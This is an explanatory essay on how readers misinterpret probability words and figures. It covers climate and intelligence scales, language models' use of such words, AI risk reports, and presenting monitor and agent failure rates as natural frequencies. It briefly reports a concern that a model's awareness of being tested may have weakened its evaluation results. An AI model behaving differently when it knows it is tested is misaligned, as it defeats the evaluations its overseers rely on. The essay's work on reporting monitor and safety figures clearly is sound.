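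Printing the range in the sentence reduced the share of best estimates outside the panel's definition from 53 to 41 per cent, which is still high given that readers could see the correct range. Confusing wording may explain some of these errors. To get enough examples of "unlikely", the researchers reworded some of the panel's statements, which produced double negatives such as "very unlikely" that heat waves "will not continue". The "less than" notation may also have confused people, because in another experiment readers did better with "0–33%" than with "<33%".

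The same pattern appears in other countries and languages. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a survey of almost 11,000 people in 17 languages. In all 25 samples, readers thought the IPCC's statements meant something closer to 50 per cent than its scientists intended. Putting the numerical range beside the word raised average agreement with the IPCC's definitions from 27 to 40 per cent and made interpretations more similar across languages. Readers who had only a link to the definitions followed it one time in eight.

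Budescu would also like the panel to change its definitions to fit ordinary usage. When he and his colleagues tried definitions based on what Americans said the words meant, about 40 per cent of British and Australian answers agreed with them, compared with 26 per cent for the official ones. N. H. Ravindranath, one of the panel's authors, saw no need for change, and told Verma, Howgego and Padma that none of the policymakers from 195 countries at a launch had "raised any serious objection". But people who misunderstand a word don't usually know it, so they have no reason to object, just as Kent's board didn't object until somebody asked for the odds.

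American intelligence agencies now have their own official scale, with ranges that don't overlap, such as 5–20 per cent for "very unlikely". In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues tested four ways of presenting its terms to 924 people, mostly members of the Australian public. With words alone, 59 per cent of people's best estimates of what a term meant fell within the official range. A link to the table raised this to 64 per cent, though fewer than half of those who had the link opened the table. A note that appeared when the reader pointed at the word raised it to 65 per cent, and putting the range in brackets after the word raised it to 82 per cent.

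Even without the brackets, readers understood the words much better here than in the climate studies. The two results aren't strictly comparable, but the intelligence scale is probably easier to guess because its ranges don't overlap and its extreme categories are less extreme. Well-chosen words therefore help, though the brackets helped much more.

### When the event colours the word

Budescu and colleagues cite work by Patt and Schrag, who found that speakers and listeners also interpret probability words differently depending on how severe the event is. Patt and Schrag suspected that this leads the public to underestimate the climate panel's probabilities. This could happen if people use stronger words for worse events. A forecaster who calls a shower "possible" might call a hurricane "likely" at the same odds. Listeners who expect this will take "likely" to mean a lower probability when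 the event is severe. They will then read the panel's "likely" the same way, although the panel chose the word by a fixed scale.

Training does not reliably prevent this. Even weather forecasters, who learn to attach particular numbers to particular phrases, translate the phrases differently in different contexts, according to research that Wintle and colleagues cite. A regulator counts severity twice if the seriousness of a harm has already influenced the word "unlikely" and she then weighs that word against the harm's severity. The phrase "low risk" is worse, because "risk" may already include severity, as it does in the EU's AI Act.

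Words also draw attention either to the possibility that something will happen or to the possibility that it won't. "There is a small chance that the agent will leak the file" and "the agent is unlikely to leak the file" could both describe a 10 per cent probability, but the first makes a reader think about why the leak might happen, while the second makes her think about why it won't. In one experiment that Wintle and colleagues describe, almost three times as many people endorsed a medical treatment when they read that there was "some possibility" it would work as when they read that its effect was "quite uncertain", although other people had given the two phrases the same numerical probability.

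Kent described the same problem in a footnote. An analyst who believes there is a 30 per cent chance of something important has to write "improbable" if he follows the table, and Kent thought this would probably sound much more negative than the analyst meant. Numbers don't completely solve this, since a 26 per cent chance of violence also sounds worse than a 74 per cent chance of none. But a reader can get from 26 to 74 by subtracting from 100, while there is no rule for converting "some possibility" into "quite uncertain".

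### What a chatbot means by "unlikely"

People now often read these words in text written by language models. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models what probability each of 11 expressions conveys, and compared the answers with averages from 20 older studies of people. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people and agreed with them about "impossible", "even chance" and "certain", but gave somewhat higher numbers for the others. The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51 per cent for the models and 37 for people.

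People's average figures for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85, and the models' to about 96, so the models were only about 5 points higher per word on average. The abstract emphasises an upward bias for negative words such as "unlikely", but the extra shift for those words was only about 2 points, and the researchers call it "suggestive rather than established". People differ from each other far more than that, with a standard deviation of about 21 points in readers' estimates for "unlikely" in Wintle and colleagues' experiment.

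Petridis and colleagues also tested whether each model converted between numbers and phrases consistently. They gave it a number, asked for a matching phrase, and then asked in a separate query what number the phrase meant. GPT-5.5's answer was within 4.5 points of the original number on average. Four smaller models were off by 26 to 28 points, slightly worse than answering "50" every time.

*Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) studied how nine models turn a forecast into words. The researchers gave the models lists of 100 probabilities, as if a forecasting program had produced them, and asked for one phrase for how likely the event was and another for how certain the forecast was. A model scored up to 1 for using stronger phrases for higher figures and lost marks for phrases it never used. The researchers call this score calibration, but it doesn't measure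 whether a human reader would recover the right number from the phrase. GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 for likelihood, and the next best model scored 0.78. For certainty, GPT-5.4 scored 0.37, and no model exceeded 0.40.

The certainty scores probably make the models look worse than they are. A model scored lower if it never called a forecast "completely uncertain", but that would have been an odd description of even the least certain forecasts, whose listed probabilities typically lay within about 7 points of their average. When the researchers measured certainty by the spread of the probabilities instead, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57.

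The two studies' results also differ on the direction of the error. Petridis and colleagues' results imply that readers will take a model's "unlikely" to mean a smaller chance than the figure the model gives for the word. But when Cerda-Mardini and colleagues compared nine models' phrases with published expert definitions, all nine models tended to overstate the likelihood, though GPT-5.4 by only 1 point on average. Most of these models were small, and the two teams used different standards. A user therefore can't correct a chatbot's "unlikely" by adding or subtracting a few points, and would do better to ask it for the number.

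### "Low" and "very low" in AI risk reports

AI developers use similar language for much worse outcomes. In early 2026, Anthropic argued in a report on Claude Opus 4.6 that the risk of the model taking autonomous actions that contribute to a catastrophe was "very low but not negligible". Later that year, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 that "we now assess the risk of catastrophic harm as low rather than very low". Neither passage gives a number or a time period. The closest the Opus 4.6 passage comes to a definition is the statement that the model does not pose "a significant risk", which is also vague.

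The standard scales do little to fill the gap. The climate panel's lowest phrase, "exceptionally unlikely", covers everything below 1 per cent, and Kent's covers 2 to 12 per cent. For a catastrophe, nearly all the differences that matter lie below 1 per cent. A yearly chance of 1 in 200 and one of 1 in 10 million would both be "exceptionally unlikely", although the first is 50,000 times the second. The guesses of juvenile court staff showed that "low" has no agreed meaning.

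Readers can tell from the words which way an assessment has moved, but not how far. After "very low" for Opus 4.6, Anthropic rated a later model, Mythos Preview, "very low, but higher than for previous models". It then moved to "low" in its August 2026 risk report. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company also now rates the risk its models posed in February as low, having rated it "very low" at the time. In June, Anthropic (2026) corrected a system card that had "low" in the summary and "very low" in the main text. A reader could see that the summary was wrong, but not whether the error was a factor of 2 or of 1,000.

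The reason for a change can also get lost. In the system card, Anthropic attributed the new rating to its "increased uncertainty" after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, but the headline of Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) suggests the models became more dangerous. Greater uncertainty is a good reason to raise an estimate because most of the risk can come from the chance that the safety argument is wrong, as in Bishop and colleagues' formula. If Anthropic had published its confidence and its worst case separately, readers could have seen which had changed.

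Words are also hard to combine, and a safety argument usually has several steps. thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a blogger's commentary on the August report, lists the company's main claims. One is that undetected severe misalignment that shows up in many situations is "very unlikely". (Misalignment here means, roughly, that a model's reasoning is unethical or violates its developer's rules.) Another is that people are "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm from such misalignment if it exists. A reader who takes these phrases to mean 1 per cent and 60 per cent gets a 0.4 per cent chance that the misalignment exists and nobody prevents the harm. A reader who takes them to mean 10 per cent and 50 per cent gets 5 per cent, about 12 times as high, though both have followed the argument correctly.

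Outside reviewers can endorse a phrase without having the same probability in mind as the people who wrote it. METR (2026) agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible", while criticising parts of the reasoning and warning that the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the results. METR's agreement has some value because it examined the argument. But the members of Kent's board also agreed on a phrase, and their odds ranged from 1 in 5 to 4 in 5. The evidence behind a rating of "very low" can also vary greatly. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* reports that Anthropic based a separate "very low" rating, for the risk that its models would automate research, mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff.

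### The case for words

Supporters of words say that a number implies more precision than anyone has. If asked for a figure, Anthropic could reasonably reply that it has never observed the catastrophe in question and so has no events from which to calculate a rate. Words can also accommodate honest disagreement between experts who would never settle on one figure.

This is a strong argument against "0.37 per cent", but a much weaker one against a range. A company that can't rule out any probability between 1 in a million and 1 in 100 can state that range, and readers will learn more from it than from "low". In Budescu and colleagues' first experiment, readers shown narrower ranges gave narrower estimates, so they noticed how precise the writer claimed to be. Vague words may add more doubt than the experts had, since the climate scientists probably disagreed less about "very likely" than their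 readers did.

Experience in one intelligence unit also suggests that the fear of false precision fades. Wintle and colleagues describe a Canadian unit where a manager named Barnes promoted phrases such as "very unlikely (1/10)" from 2004 to 2011. Staff resisted at first, partly because readers might think someone had calculated the figures scientifically. Barnes reported that staff got used to the numbers and that people paid more attention to the judgments.

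Sometimes nobody can honestly give even a wide range. Kent's solution was to write only "possible", but so many people take that word to mean "50 per cent" that it needs an explanation. A plain sentence such as "we cannot estimate this probability" would be safer.

The other main argument is that words suit people who are uneasy with numbers. Some evidence supports this. Among participants who could see the official ranges in some form, those with weaker number skills agreed with the ranges less. But this doesn't show that such readers understand words alone any better, and in the experiments with the public, people generally misread words. Words are also unreliable for ranking risks. Without ranges in the text, 64 per cent of Budescu and colleagues' participants put at least one pair of phrases in the wrong order, for instance by giving "likely" a higher figure than "very likely", compared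 with 50 per cent when the text included ranges.

A writer can use both. In the experiments that worked best, the numerical range followed the word in brackets, where a reader who dislikes numbers can skip it.

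## Which ways of presenting a safety figure reduce misreading?

With a numerical range beside a word, readers know roughly which number the writer meant, but they can still draw the wrong conclusion from it. Combining several numbers is especially hard. Suppose that a monitor, a program that watches what an AI agent does, flags 99 per cent of the agent's bad actions and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the good ones. If 1 action in 1,000 is bad, how likely is it that a flagged action is bad? Anyone who answers "99 per cent" has made the error of the transposed conditional. The right answer is

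0.99 × 0.001 / (0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.999) ≈ 0.09,

or 9 per cent.

Natural frequencies make this easier to see. They are counts of cases in which every subgroup comes from the same stated total. Of 100,000 actions, 100 are bad and 99,900 are good. The monitor flags 99 of the bad ones and 999 of the good ones.

| | Bad actions | Good actions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 99 | 999 | 1,098 |
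| Not flagged | 1 | 98,901 | 98,902 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Of the 1,098 flagged actions, 99 are bad, or about 1 in 11. The monitor is useful, because someone who checks those 1,098 actions will find all but one of the 100 bad ones. But a company that shut down its agent at every flag would be wrong roughly ten times in eleven.

The counts must all be out of the same total number of actions. "The monitor flags 99 of every 100 bad actions and 1 of every 100 good ones" uses counts, but doesn't show that bad actions are rare. The counts in the table are also right for only one base rate, 1 bad action in 1,000. If attackers raised the share of bad actions to 1 in 100, half of all flags would be right. If the share fell to 1 in 10,000, only about 1 flag in 100 would be. The share may be unknown for a new agent, and counts calculated from a guess look just like counts of real actions,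 so a developer should say where the 1 in 1,000 came from.

### How much the counts help

In 1995, the psychologists Gigerenzer and Hoffrage compared natural frequencies with probabilities as ways of presenting Bayesian reasoning problems. According to the literature review *The Use of Visualizations to Improve Bayesian Reasoning* (2023), 48 per cent of participants answered correctly when given natural frequencies, compared with 22 per cent when given probabilities.

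Success rates across the whole literature are lower. In *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective*, McDowell and Jacobs (2016) analysed 90 results from 30 papers and confirmed that natural frequencies help, though by less when both versions of a problem came with a picture. In their full meta-analysis, published in 2017, the average success rate was 4 per cent with probabilities and 24 per cent with natural frequencies, so about three-quarters of people failed even with the better format.

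In *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018) asked participants to write down their working. Many had turned the counts back into probabilities and then needed the harder formula. The researchers attribute this to habit, since German schools teach students to calculate with probabilities, and some students may think that counting isn't proper mathematics.

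A developer can avoid much of this difficulty by stating the answer. The participants had to work out the result themselves, but a safety report can say that 99 of the 1,098 flagged actions would be bad, and give the other counts so that readers can check it. This may matter most for people who are weak with numbers. *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning* (Chapman and Liu, 2009), a study of 342 college students, found that natural frequencies mainly helped those who were already good with numbers.

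Lawyers also benefit from natural frequencies. In *Communicating Statistical DNA Evidence*, Lindsey, Hertwig and Gigerenzer (2003) gave 127 advanced law students and 27 professional jurists in Germany the files of two rape cases. In both cases, a laboratory had matched the defendant's DNA to the crime scene. An expert testified that 1 person in a million has this DNA profile and reported how often laboratories announce a match by mistake. Each participant read one file with the figures given as probabilities and the other with the figures given as natural frequencies.

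When the evidence was given as probabilities, only one student and a few of the professionals could work out the chance that a man who matched had the profile, or that he was the source of the DNA. With natural frequencies, 40 to 50 per cent of the students and 70 to 75 per cent of the professionals could. Most people who answered wrongly either subtracted the percentage of people with the profile from 100 per cent, which gives a figure such as 99.9999 per cent, or repeated a number from the testimony. Seeing the natural-frequency version first did not teach people to solve the probability version.

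Participants who read probabilities also convicted between one and a half times and twice as often as those who read natural frequencies. Lindsey and colleagues attribute this to people understanding natural frequencies better, which is plausible in these cases because laboratory errors were far more common than chance matches. But a lower conviction rate does not by itself prove that people understood the evidence. Nance and Morris, in *Juror Understanding of DNA Evidence*, found that jurors tended to give a DNA match too little weight, and that a better presentation could partly correct this. Learning of fairly high laboratory error rates either made no difference to jurors or made them more willing to convict.

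A party can also choose the wording that suits its case. Lindsey and colleagues describe an experiment by Koehler in which mock jurors considered a match that 1 person in 1,000 would share. Some read that the suspect had a 0.1 per cent chance of matching if he was not the source, and most of them were 99 per cent certain that he was the source. Others read that one in a thousand people in Houston who were not the source would also match, and more than a third of them were 99 per cent certain that he was not the source. A court could reduce the advantage of choosing the wording by requiring both sides to use the same format.

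### Pictures and training

A frequency tree is a diagram that splits a total into smaller groups, with a count at every branch. For the monitor, 100,000 actions split into 100 bad and 99,900 good, and each group then splits into flagged and unflagged. *Natural frequency trees improve diagnostic efficiency in Bayesian reasoning* (2021) reports an experiment in which 60 per cent of answers were right with a frequency tree, compared with 42 per cent with the same counts in a text. When probabilities replaced the counts, only 22 per cent were right with a tree and 6 per cent with a text. People were also faster with the frequency tree, taking a median of 2 minutes 56 seconds, compared with 4 minutes 36 seconds for the text with counts.

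Another kind of picture, the icon array, has one small symbol for each case and colours those that go wrong. It works well for 3 patients in 100, but an array for the monitor would need 100,000 symbols. A designer could instead draw 11 flags and colour one, which would answer the question about flagged actions but leave out the bad action that the monitor missed. The evidence on pictures is mixed, according to the 2023 literature review, so a developer shouldn't assume that a picture will help.

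A judge or regulator who regularly reads such figures could also learn to convert them. Steib, Büchter and colleagues, in *How to teach Bayesian reasoning* (2025), taught 255 law students and 260 medical students with computer courses lasting about half an hour. The test problems gave only probabilities, as real documents usually do. One asked how likely it is that a face-recognition alarm at a football ground has picked out a banned fan, if 0.5 per cent of the crowd are banned and the software flags 80 per cent of them and 1 per cent of everyone else. (The answer is 29 per cent.)

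One course used a double tree. It splits the total into bad and good cases from the top and into flagged and unflagged cases from the bottom, so it contains every number in the monitor's table. The figures below are the researchers' estimates of the share of correct answers for a student with average school mathematics grades.

| Course | Before | Straight after | About eight weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
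| None | 15% | 26% | 25% |
| Natural frequencies without a diagram | 15% | 56% | 34% |
| Tree with probabilities | 15% | 58% | 38% |
| Double tree with natural frequencies | 15% | 72% | 57% |

Teaching natural frequencies without a diagram worked no better than teaching the ordinary probability tree used in German schools. Law students who took the course gained no lasting benefit over those who took none. The course also did little to reduce the transposed conditional, which the three courses with diagrams reduced more. A fourth course, which used a square divided into areas proportional to the probabilities, was no better than natural frequencies alone, perhaps because students found the square hard to draw.

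Doctors have made larger gains. *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* (2015) reports that 21 per cent of 160 gynaecologists could say how likely a woman with a positive mammogram was to have breast cancer, and that 87 per cent could after learning to translate the probabilities into natural frequencies. The article adds that the technique helps judges, but it cites the German experiment, which had only 27 professional participants. That is too little evidence to promise courts the result the gynaecologists achieved.

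### Both outcomes, and a range around the estimate

An agent that makes a mistake in 1 task out of 100 also completes 99 without one. Giving both figures should make it harder for a writer to steer readers by choosing one. People respond differently to "26 per cent likely to be violent" and "74 per cent likely to be nonviolent", but there is much less evidence that printing both figures solves this problem. A second number can also make the first harder to remember, as happened in the election experiments. Here the two figures at least add up to 100 per cent, so a reader can check one against the other.

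Many experts worry that giving a range around an estimate will make the public trust them less. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this in four online experiments and one on the BBC News website. In the first, 1,122 people read about unemployment, tigers or global warming. Some saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 people unemployed in the UK. Others also saw a range, "minimum 1,413,000 to maximum 1,555,000", or a sentence saying there was some uncertainty and the number could be somewhat higher or lower.

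| | Trust in the number | Trust in the source |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate only | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Estimate with a range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Estimate with the vague sentence | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The drop in trust with the range was small enough to be due to chance. The vague sentence clearly reduced trust in the number. It also reduced trust in the source, though by less, and a second experiment did not reproduce the effect on the source.

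*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison with 10,519 people in 12 countries. Participants read that about 17 per cent of people in their seventies who caught COVID-19 needed hospital care, and some also saw "(range between 10% and 34%)". The range slightly lowered trust in the number and had no effect on trust in the source. A second study, with British participants, found similarly small effects for forecasts of deaths. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* (2019) reports that in several studies 25 to 49 per cent of participants took ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, but 8 to 20 per cent took them as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence.

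These experiments are more reassuring about trust than about understanding. When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the width of the unemployment range, people's ratings of the number's uncertainty did not detectably change. They may not have known whether 142,000 is a wide range for unemployment. Ranges of probabilities should be easier to judge because readers know that probabilities run from 0 to 100%, and readers of the climate panel's reports did respond to narrower ranges. A developer can also express both ends of the range as consequences, such as "between 16 and 40 mistakes a year".

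### How strong is the knowledge behind the number?

A range covers what Kerr and colleagues call direct uncertainty, or doubt about the number itself. It leaves out indirect uncertainty, which is doubt about the evidence behind the number, such as whether the testers chose realistic tasks. A large test can therefore give a narrow range even if it measured the wrong thing.

*Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) proposes stating this second kind of doubt separately. An assessor who is unsure of a probability gives a range, then rates the knowledge behind it as strong, moderate or weak, based on her methods, data and main assumptions. She might put the chance that a model gives inaccurate information at between 25 and 50 per cent, meaning she thinks it at least as likely as two heads in two coin tosses and at most as likely as heads in one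 toss.

The rating is meant to help someone decide what to do next. Suppose two agents each come with the figure "1 task in 100 goes wrong". For the first, the developer counted 100 mistakes in 10,000 randomly chosen customer tasks. For the second, three engineers read the design and agreed on 1 per cent. A buyer who sees "weak" beside the second figure knows that a month's trial could change it a great deal. The rating doesn't measure the quality of the assessors' work. Wilson and colleagues point out that a careful assessment of a subject with little data will report weak knowledge, while a sloppy one may have plenty of data.

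AI researchers often leave out even the simpler kind of doubt. Wilson and colleagues reviewed studies of whether AI hiring tools are fair, and found that 75 per cent of the results had no estimate of how much they might vary. They propose an "AI Risk Report Card" that would include both kinds of doubt, but acknowledge that somebody still has to test whether it helps.

Knowledge ratings such as "weak" and "moderate" are vague, like "low" and "unlikely", and two assessors could easily use them differently. There is also no rule for combining the rating with the number, so one regulator might treat "1 in 1,000, weak knowledge" as 1 in 1,000 and another as 1 in 50. Writing the reason beside the rating, for example "weak: three engineers' opinion, no tests", would help because a reader who disagrees with the word can then use the facts.

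### Testing whether the decision maker understands

All these methods change the document. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) propose examining the person who reads it. They argue that the existence of a safety case used to be good evidence that its writers understood the system, but that it is weaker evidence now that companies are in a hurry and AI can write a coherent document that nobody has thought through.

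Under one proposal, the person who approves a system would sign a "Personal Understanding Statement", in which she claims, with evidence, that she understands enough to make this decision. The statement covers the system in its setting, the argument that the system is safe, the decision itself, and the reasons for framing the decision that way. For each, she has to show that she can explain it, reason about it, predict the effect of a change, challenge it, and revise her view. She also lists what she doesn't understand and says whether it matters.

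One way to test a manager who relies on the monitor is to ask her what would happen to the flags if bad actions became ten times as common. If she answers that the share of correct flags would rise from about 1 in 11 to 1 in 2, she understands how that share depends on the base rate. If she says that 99 per cent would still be correct, she has misunderstood the figure, and signing the safety case does not correct that. She should also get the question in more than one format, because the German lawyers who succeeded with counts mostly failed with equivalent percentages.

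Barrett and colleagues tried their method on a fictional robotics company that wants an AI agent to write code for robots working alongside people. They also applied it to the argument of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where the uncertainty and the stakes are much greater. They were able to write suitable tests for the robotics case, and looking for gaps in understanding led them to improve the system's design and its safety argument. But they have not yet given the tests to decision makers, so nobody knows whether people who pass make better decisions. A company could also coach its managers to pass. Even so, a few questions take little time to ask, and wrong answers are informative, more so than right ones.

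### The case against a number

Some researchers object that better presentation can't help if a percentage is the wrong way to express the doubt. In *Beyond Quantification*, Delacroix, Robinson and colleagues (2025) accept that a doctor can usefully hear that an infection is 70 per cent likely to be bacterial. But suppose a patient keeps returning with vague, changing complaints that might be signs of abuse at home. The doctor must decide how to interpret them, whether asking directly would put the patient in danger, and what to write in the record. More data would not settle all of these questions, since good doctors can disagree about what care requires. Delacroix and colleagues fear that software that reports only probabilities will draw attention away from such questions, and that doctors may gradually lose the skill of noticing them.

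One proposal is for the members of each profession to work out together how AI systems should express doubt. A system might suggest giving the patient more time to talk, for example, instead of printing a score for abuse. The proposal has no experiments to show that it leads to better care.

The same difficulty affects the monitor, because someone had to decide which actions count as bad before anyone could say that it catches 99 per cent of them. If an agent tells a customer's family about his debts because he once asked it to "keep them informed", reasonable people may disagree about whether the agent did wrong. Reporting how often reviewers disagree would be useful, but it would not show who is right.

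Fauriat (2026), in *The frame problem in quantitative practice*, objects more broadly that every calculation starts from a choice of what to include, which Fauriat calls its frame. Whatever the analyst leaves out "does not appear at all", even as a wider range. In Bertrand Russell's example, a bird that gets food every morning becomes more confident each day that it will get food the next. Its arithmetic is correct, but it is most confident on the day the farmer kills it. The Therac-25's makers had a similar problem when they calculated the chance of the wrong dose without including software errors. Fauriat discloses that Anthropic's Claude generated the article's prose, but the argument is old and doesn't depend on who wrote it.

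Fauriat concludes that no formal method can deal with this kind of doubt. That is right about the particular omission, since nobody can put a probability on a fault they haven't thought of, but it is too strong if it means that numbers can't help at all. Counting how often past safety claims were wrong, as Bishop and colleagues want, would give a rough allowance for what the present argument has missed. Fauriat would reply that choosing which past claims to count is another judgment, but a rough allowance is usually better than none, and readers will make none if the report gives only the calculated figure.

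A company that would rather not publish its failure rate could use the argument against numbers as an excuse, saying that safety is too complex for percentages. It should therefore say exactly which question it can't answer with a number, and still count what it can. Fauriat suggests four questions that a reader without technical training can ask about any figure stated with confidence: under what conditions it holds, what would change it, how it is most likely to be wrong, and what the analysts deliberately left out. "We did not consider that" is a useful answer to the last question.

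### "99 per cent safe", rewritten

Suppose that the seller of an AI agent has good grounds for saying that "this AI agent is 99 per cent safe". With invented but consistent figures, the claim could become:

> In a test of 2,000 office tasks, this agent made a harmful mistake in 20 and completed 1,980 without one. A harmful mistake means sending money or information to the wrong person, or deleting a file that somebody still needed. An office that gives it 50 similar tasks a week should expect about 26 such mistakes a year. Allowing for the size of the test, the yearly average could be from 16 to 40 (95 per cent confidence). The developer ran the test in March 2026 on version 3.2, with its normal safeguards on, using tasks chosen at random from customers' requests. Two people checked each result. Only 40 of the tasks were payments. None of these went wrong, but the failure rate for payments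 could still be as high as 7 in 100. Nobody tried to trick the agent during the test, so the figures do not cover attacks. They also do not cover later versions, or mistakes that take more than a month to come to light. The developer cannot estimate the chance that the test missed an important kind of harm.

Experiments directly support some of this. People often guess wrongly what a percentage refers to, and patients became less anxious when their psychiatrist gave the figure as a number of patients out of 10, so it makes sense to name the event and state how many tasks it would occur in. Giving the range should reduce trust in the seller only a little, and van der Bles and colleagues' results suggest that saying "the number could be somewhat higher or lower" would reduce it more. Using counts instead of percentages probably matters less here than for the monitor, because natural frequencies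 help most when a reader has to combine a base rate with an error rate. In the experiments on accumulating risks, counts out of 100 worked no better than percentages.

The evidence for giving a yearly figure is indirect. Most people can't correctly work out how a risk adds up over time, and a reader who sees "26 mistakes a year" doesn't have to. Giving both the 20 failures and the 1,980 successes is a reasonable precaution against one-sided wording.

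The case for including the test conditions, the number of payments and the list of exclusions rests on reasoning alone. A reader needs them to judge whether the 20 in 2,000 applies to her office, but she may not read them or use them correctly. The statement is also about thirty times as long as the claim it replaces. Only one reader in eight followed the link to the climate panel's definitions, so the seller should put the most important facts first and keep the exclusions on the same page.

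The seller could test the statement before publishing it. She could show the old claim to 50 customers and the new one to another 50, and ask each customer how many mistakes they would expect in a year, whether the figure covers payments, and whether it covers attacks. If most readers of the new version still think it covers attacks, she should move the sentence about attacks to the top and test again.
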